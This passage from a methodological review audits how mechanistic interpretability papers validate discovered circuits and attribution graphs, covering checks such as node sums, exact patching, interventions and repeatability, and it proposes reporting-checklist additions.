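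One survey of ten hand-picked papers found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to get from a validation score, such as faithfulness, to a causal claim, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated the score as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both about ways that validation can fail, treated the score and the causal claim as separate questions.

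Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details. Between 19 and 26 relied on a validation score in this way, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The coders recorded no assumptions section in any of the 30, but they couldn't tell from abstracts which sections the papers contained, so this adds little to the first result.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an AI system to audit interpretability research, partly by checking whether the stated experiments match the code. Consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time on average, and checks of whether the code ran properly failed 60% of the time. The sample includes reports written by AI research agents, so these aren't failure rates for published papers. The audit's consistency checks also differ from the arithmetic checks discussed here.

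### A small audit of seven papers

The audit below covers seven papers from 2025 and 2026:

- Hanna and colleagues present circuit-tracer, the library for attribution graphs described earlier.
- Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present a library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes them to circuit-tracer.
- Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, present a library with thirteen discovery algorithms and several ways to evaluate their output.
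- *DifFRACT* builds attribution graphs for image generators.
- Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, sort a graph's features into labelled groups according to how they respond to related prompts.
- *Beyond Patching* ranks attention heads and MLP matrices using gradients from paraphrased prompts, without corrupted inputs.
- Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from features that sparse autoencoders have learned.

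The sample is a hand-picked mixture of methods, tools and applications, not a census. It leaves out papers written to study one of the checks, such as Vaidyanathan and colleagues' work on interactions, because they would report that check by definition. The codes cover each paper's method and main validation experiment, so they may miss a check that appears only in an appendix or in released code.

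"Number" means the paper reports a value for the result, possibly in a plot. "No number" means it states a result without a value. "By construction" means it relies on an identity that the method guarantees. A dash means the check doesn't apply to that kind of output.

| Paper | Node sums | Effect sums | Exact patching | Multi-step interventions | Equivalent rewriting | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
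| Hanna and colleagues | By construction | – | – | Number | Not found | Not found |
| Draye and colleagues | By construction | – | – | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| *DifFRACT* | Number | – | – | Number | Not found | Not found |
| Birardi and Paulo | By construction | – | – | Number | Not found | Not found |
| Seth and colleagues | – | By construction | Not found | – | Not found | No number |
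| *Beyond Patching* | – | – | Number | – | Not found | Number (gradients only) |
| Marks and colleagues | – | Not found | No number | Not found | Not found | Number (held-out prompts only) |

| Check | Papers it applies to | Number | No number | By construction | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node sums | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Effect sums | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact patching | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
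| Multi-step interventions | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equivalent rewriting | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Repeatability | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 28 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The papers report a number in 7 of the 28 cases where a check applies. They report intervention tests most often, and none reports a test of equivalent rewriting. The sample is too small to estimate rates for the field. Even if it were random, finding no rewriting tests in seven papers would be compatible with up to 35% of all papers reporting one.

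#### Sums

Among the four papers with attribution graphs, only *DifFRACT* measures how far off the sums are after it discards and prunes edges. The other three start from graphs whose sums are exact by construction, then prune them or group their features without reporting a residual.

Seth and colleagues recommend edge attribution patching with integrated gradients as the default discovery method and state that it satisfies the sum-to-total property, but they don't report a sum. By their formula, the property is guaranteed only for the edges into one component, whose scores add up to the effect of patching that component's whole input. Summing the scores of all edges would count the same effects more than once, because the edges don't form a cut.

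#### Exact patching

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact effects and found it accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimates the effect. They therefore switched to integrated gradients. The paper's main text reports this finding about accuracy without figures and refers to an appendix for the details.

*Beyond Patching* tests its ranking by patching the top heads as a group, for every group size from 1 to 144. This is a real intervention, but it can't show whether any single head's score is right. The paper also describes the test in two incompatible ways. It defines the metric as patching clean activations into the corrupted run, but its problem statement and the caption to its main results describe patching corrupted activations into the clean run. The two directions can rank heads very differently, so readers need to know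 which one the paper used.

#### Interventions

Birardi and Paulo ran the largest set of interventions, 44,596 on Gemma 2 2B, with attention free to change. They suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, when asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they might try to change the answer from "Austin" to another state's capital. As a control, they intervened on the same number of random features from the same layers.

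| Subject | Pairs | Answer redirected, labelled features | Answer redirected, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A pair counts as redirected if any of seven combinations of feature groups works. When the default amplification factor of 20 fails, the procedure also searches for a better one. The random control is scored on the best of only three feature sets, but this can't explain a difference as large as 72.8% against 0.7%. The rates overstate how often a combination fixed in advance would work. They also don't test the graph's edge weights, because the researchers didn't predict the size of any effect.

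#### Repeatability

None of the seven papers reports, in its main validation experiments, how much the circuits found in separate runs overlap. *Beyond Patching* promises circuits that are stable across paraphrases, but its diagnostic table compares gradients rather than circuits. The ratio of gradient variation between paraphrases of one prompt to gradient variation between different prompts ranges from 0.13 for a version of subject-verb agreement to 0.81 for a task about coloured objects. A low ratio makes stable circuits more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

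Marks and colleagues run their circuits on held-out prompts, which tests the circuits but not the search that found them. They leave the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early layers process individual words, and the held-out prompts contain different words from the training prompts. *DifFRACT* repeats two of its analyses on other image generators, which also doesn't show whether a second run on the original model would return the same graph.

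Seth and colleagues write that their gradient-based methods produce "highly stable circuits across data resamples" and refer to their validation on the indirect-object task. The table for that experiment reports patching and ablation scores, overlap with the published circuit, and running times, but no measure of stability.

### Reporting a check and passing it

A paper can report a check and fail it, or report a value that nobody knows how to judge. These are the seven numbers from the audit:

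| Paper | Check | Value | Threshold set by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DifFRACT* | Node sums | Mean residual of 7.9% (image) and 5.1% (text) before pruning | None |
| *DifFRACT* | Interventions | Mean rank correlation of 0.68 (image) and 0.55 (text) | None |
| Hanna and colleagues | Interventions | "Austin" falls from 44% to 9% | None |
| Birardi and Paulo | Interventions | 18.9% to 77.8% of answers redirected | Must beat matched random features; met in all four subjects |
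| *Beyond Patching* | Exact patching | Similar to or better than edge attribution patching on six tasks | None |
| *Beyond Patching* | Repeatability | Ratio of 0.13 to 0.81 | None |
| Marks and colleagues | Repeatability | About 100 nodes (Pythia-70M) or 500 (Gemma 2 2B) explain most of the behaviour on held-out prompts | None; 1 is ideal |

Only one of the seven has an explicit condition that the result could have failed. The others have no agreed standard, so readers can only compare them with a baseline or with similar studies.

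Sometimes the reported faithfulness is clearly poor. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits on one phrasing of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and tested them on others. With edge attribution patching and 5% of the edges, four circuits had faithfulness between −0.52 and 0.12 on the phrasing each was found on. One scored −0.12 on its own phrasing and 0.20 on another. These figures are for one method and one circuit size, but they show why a table of cross-tests should include each circuit's score on its original prompts. Without that score, a reader might take 0.20 for a failure to generalise, when the circuit hardly works on any phrasing.

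A good score may also belong to a different circuit from the one a paper interprets in detail. Marks and colleagues show that their method can reach high faithfulness with enough nodes, but they chose smaller circuits for their detailed case study to keep the number of features manageable. Those circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, and both have a faithfulness of 0.21.

Which of two circuits looks better can depend on which version of a check a paper reports. In the experiment by Seth and colleagues, one algorithm's circuit scored 1.00 when they patched the rest of GPT-2 small with corrupted activations, but 0.22 when they set the rest to zero. A second algorithm's circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the same tests, but none of that algorithm's top 15 components were among the 15 attention heads used as the reference.

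*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the more faithful of two circuits is better. It ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task, then compared circuits of equal size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts. In one group of these misranked pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lost an average of 11.75 percentage points of performance. That average covers only misranked pairs, so it isn't the expected loss from choosing by faithfulness in general.

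Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate circuits also tends to overstate its faithfulness. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many circuits and refine their hypotheses as they go. Suppose 100 circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and the measurements are independent, each with a standard error of 0.03. The best measured score will average about 0.875. Measuring the chosen circuit again on new prompts removes this bias.

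Few papers report how much they searched for the circuits they present. *DifFRACT*, a good exception, reports inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. It kept graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. For ten of the intervention experiments, people also judged the images without knowing which came from an intervention.

### What tools and benchmarks measure by default

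Researchers are more likely to report a number that their software prints. By default, the command-line tool in circuit-tracer 0.5.0 keeps nodes carrying 80% of the influence and edges carrying 98%, and limits a graph to 7,500 features. The package page lists no option for adding up a node's inputs or comparing a prediction with an intervention. If the limit excludes active features, the sums may fall short even in an unpruned graph. This version comes from a different GitHub account than the one linked in the paper.

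The library has what a user needs to run several checks. It returns the matrix of direct effects, from which the user can calculate node sums and the replacement score, and it supports interventions on features. But the user has to write the comparison, choose a tolerance and make the predictions.

Draye and colleagues evaluate CLT-Forge mainly by its scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report a replacement score of about 0.8, a completeness score of about 0.95, and transcoders that explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance. They present these results as evidence that the library reproduces the behaviour of existing implementations. But matching scores are weak evidence that the graphs are correct, because the replacement and completeness scores can both stay perfect when an edge is missing. A stronger test would be to run two implementations on the same transcoder and prompt and compare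 the edges.

The study by Birardi and Paulo gives another reason not to rely on these scores alone, because much higher scores came with almost no improvement in an intervention test. For the Dallas prompt, their automatic method placed 458 features into eight groups. On Neuronpedia's stricter versions of the scores, these groups reached 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, while a human annotator's 21 features in five groups reached only 0.70 and 0.30. When the researchers tried to redirect the answers for 49 other states to "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38.

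CircuitKIT runs the widest set of diagnostics by default:

1. Patching everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations
2. Ablating everything outside it
3. Stability across resampled data
4. Robustness to paraphrases, distracting sentences and other changes to the prompt
5. Comparison with random circuits and with components chosen by the size of their weights
6. Transfer to a related task

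It also marks a faithfulness score as invalid when the clean and corrupted metrics are nearly equal, which avoids the problem of small denominators. But the list includes only one of the audit's six checks, repeatability. Users must run any tests of sums, gradient estimates or equivalent rewritings themselves.

Seth and colleagues also compare their library, CircuitKIT, with other software. By their count, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which ranks discovery methods on fixed datasets, covers two of the six diagnostics. Auto-Circuit partly covers two, InterpBench partly covers one, and TransformerLens, a general library for accessing a model's activations, covers none. Seth and colleagues chose the categories themselves, so the counts favour CircuitKIT. None of the six categories includes node sums or equivalent rewriting, so a benchmark could cover all six without testing either.

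### Why some checks are rare

#### Cost

Seth and colleagues say they made a seventh diagnostic optional because running discovery again takes time. That diagnostic measures whether changes to a model based on its circuit have consistent effects when the circuit is rediscovered. In their timings on GPT-2 small, discovery and two evaluations took 87 seconds with integrated gradients and 3,322 seconds with a method that tests edges one at a time. At those speeds, 100 bootstrap samples would take about two and a half hours with the first method and almost four days with the second.

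Computing time is therefore a good explanation for why bootstrap tests are missing when the method is slow or the model is large. It doesn't explain why rewriting tests are missing, since they need only one more run on a rewritten model, which takes less than two minutes with the faster method. Adding up a node's incoming edges takes almost no time once the graph exists.

Researchers' time may matter more than computing time. Hanna and colleagues write that the tools for finding, viewing and verifying feature circuits are complex and spread across several libraries. Seth and colleagues similarly complain that the code for discovery methods is split across repositories with incompatible formats. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one attribution graph, which makes it time-consuming to compare interpretations across many prompts.

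#### Identities taken from the derivation

A sum is worth checking even when the mathematics guarantees that it is exact. Hanna and colleagues describe the direct effects in their graphs as exact, and Seth and colleagues cite the properties of integrated gradients. These claims hold under the conditions of the derivation, but the finished output may no longer meet those conditions, as the residuals in *DifFRACT* show.

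#### No agreed tolerance

Without an agreed tolerance, researchers can't tell whether a 7% residual is a success or a problem to fix before publication. Méloux and colleagues suggest a threshold for a stable circuit, but only tentatively. Comparing papers doesn't resolve this either, because each code repository fixes its own choice of ablation, as Seth and colleagues point out. The lack of standards could plausibly lead researchers to leave checks out, particularly when reviewers might read the value as a failure, but none of these sources shows that it does.

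### Using a reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a prediction among input features. They present it as a proposal, not an adopted standard, and exclude mechanistic interpretability on the grounds that it doesn't score each input feature. But attribution patching scores each component, so most of the items apply to it with small changes.

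The first items on the checklist are the easiest to adapt to circuits. They cover the model and the exact output being explained, the units that receive scores, and any grouping, rescaling or use of absolute values. For a circuit, this information would show whether a method merged token positions or discarded signs. The checklist also includes the baseline, which for circuits means the corrupted prompts and the type of ablation. Later items cover the number of integration steps, random seeds, approximation error and known failure modes.

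One sanity check that the discovery literature could use more often is to randomise the model's weights or the training labels and confirm that the attributions change. If a discovery method finds an equally convincing circuit in a randomised model, the circuit it finds in the trained model is weak evidence of what that model learned.

For the six checks in the audit, the checklist would need some additions:

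| Check | What the checklist already asks for | What a circuit paper should add |
|---|---|---|
| Node sums | Which mathematical properties the method satisfies | The residual before and after each reduction, its formula, and the share from error nodes |
| Effect sums | The same, and the approximation error | The sum, the total effect, and the set of components included |
| Exact patching | The approximation error | Exact patches of a sample that includes low-ranked components |
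| Multi-step interventions | A measure of faithfulness | Predictions made beforehand, the type of patching, and results for all tested pairs |
| Equivalent rewriting | Whether the method gives equivalent models the same attributions | The rewriting used, the match in outputs, and the change in the circuit |
| Repeatability | Seeds and a measure of stability | Overlap between circuits from resampled prompts, with the overlap expected by chance |

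The item on mathematical properties is the weakest for this purpose, because a study can comply by stating that a method satisfies the sum-to-total property without adding up any scores. Studies could then keep relying on the derivation. The requirement about equivalent models also needs to be limited to reversible rewritings.

An item is easy to miss, even in the checklist's own examples. The instructions require at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability, but the summary table lists "faithfulness or stability". One of the two worked examples, a credit-risk model, reports a faithfulness measure but no stability measure.

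*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. It covers held-out data, interventions, comparison with null baselines, stability across random seeds, and whether researchers explored ties during pruning. A tie occurs when removing either of two components looks equally good, and the choice might lead to a different circuit. An accompanying tool fills in a scorecard. A toy explanation of the indirect-object task passed most items but failed the checks for multiple seeds and pruning ties.

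This list fits circuits better than the one by Sarpong and Commey, but a tick for "held-out data" would look the same whether faithfulness was 0.95 or 0.21. Lin and Liu, who want conferences to add their own requirements to submission checklists, acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Asking for the measured value, the formula and the number of circuits tried would make empty answers easier to spot and give researchers the data they need to agree on tolerances.
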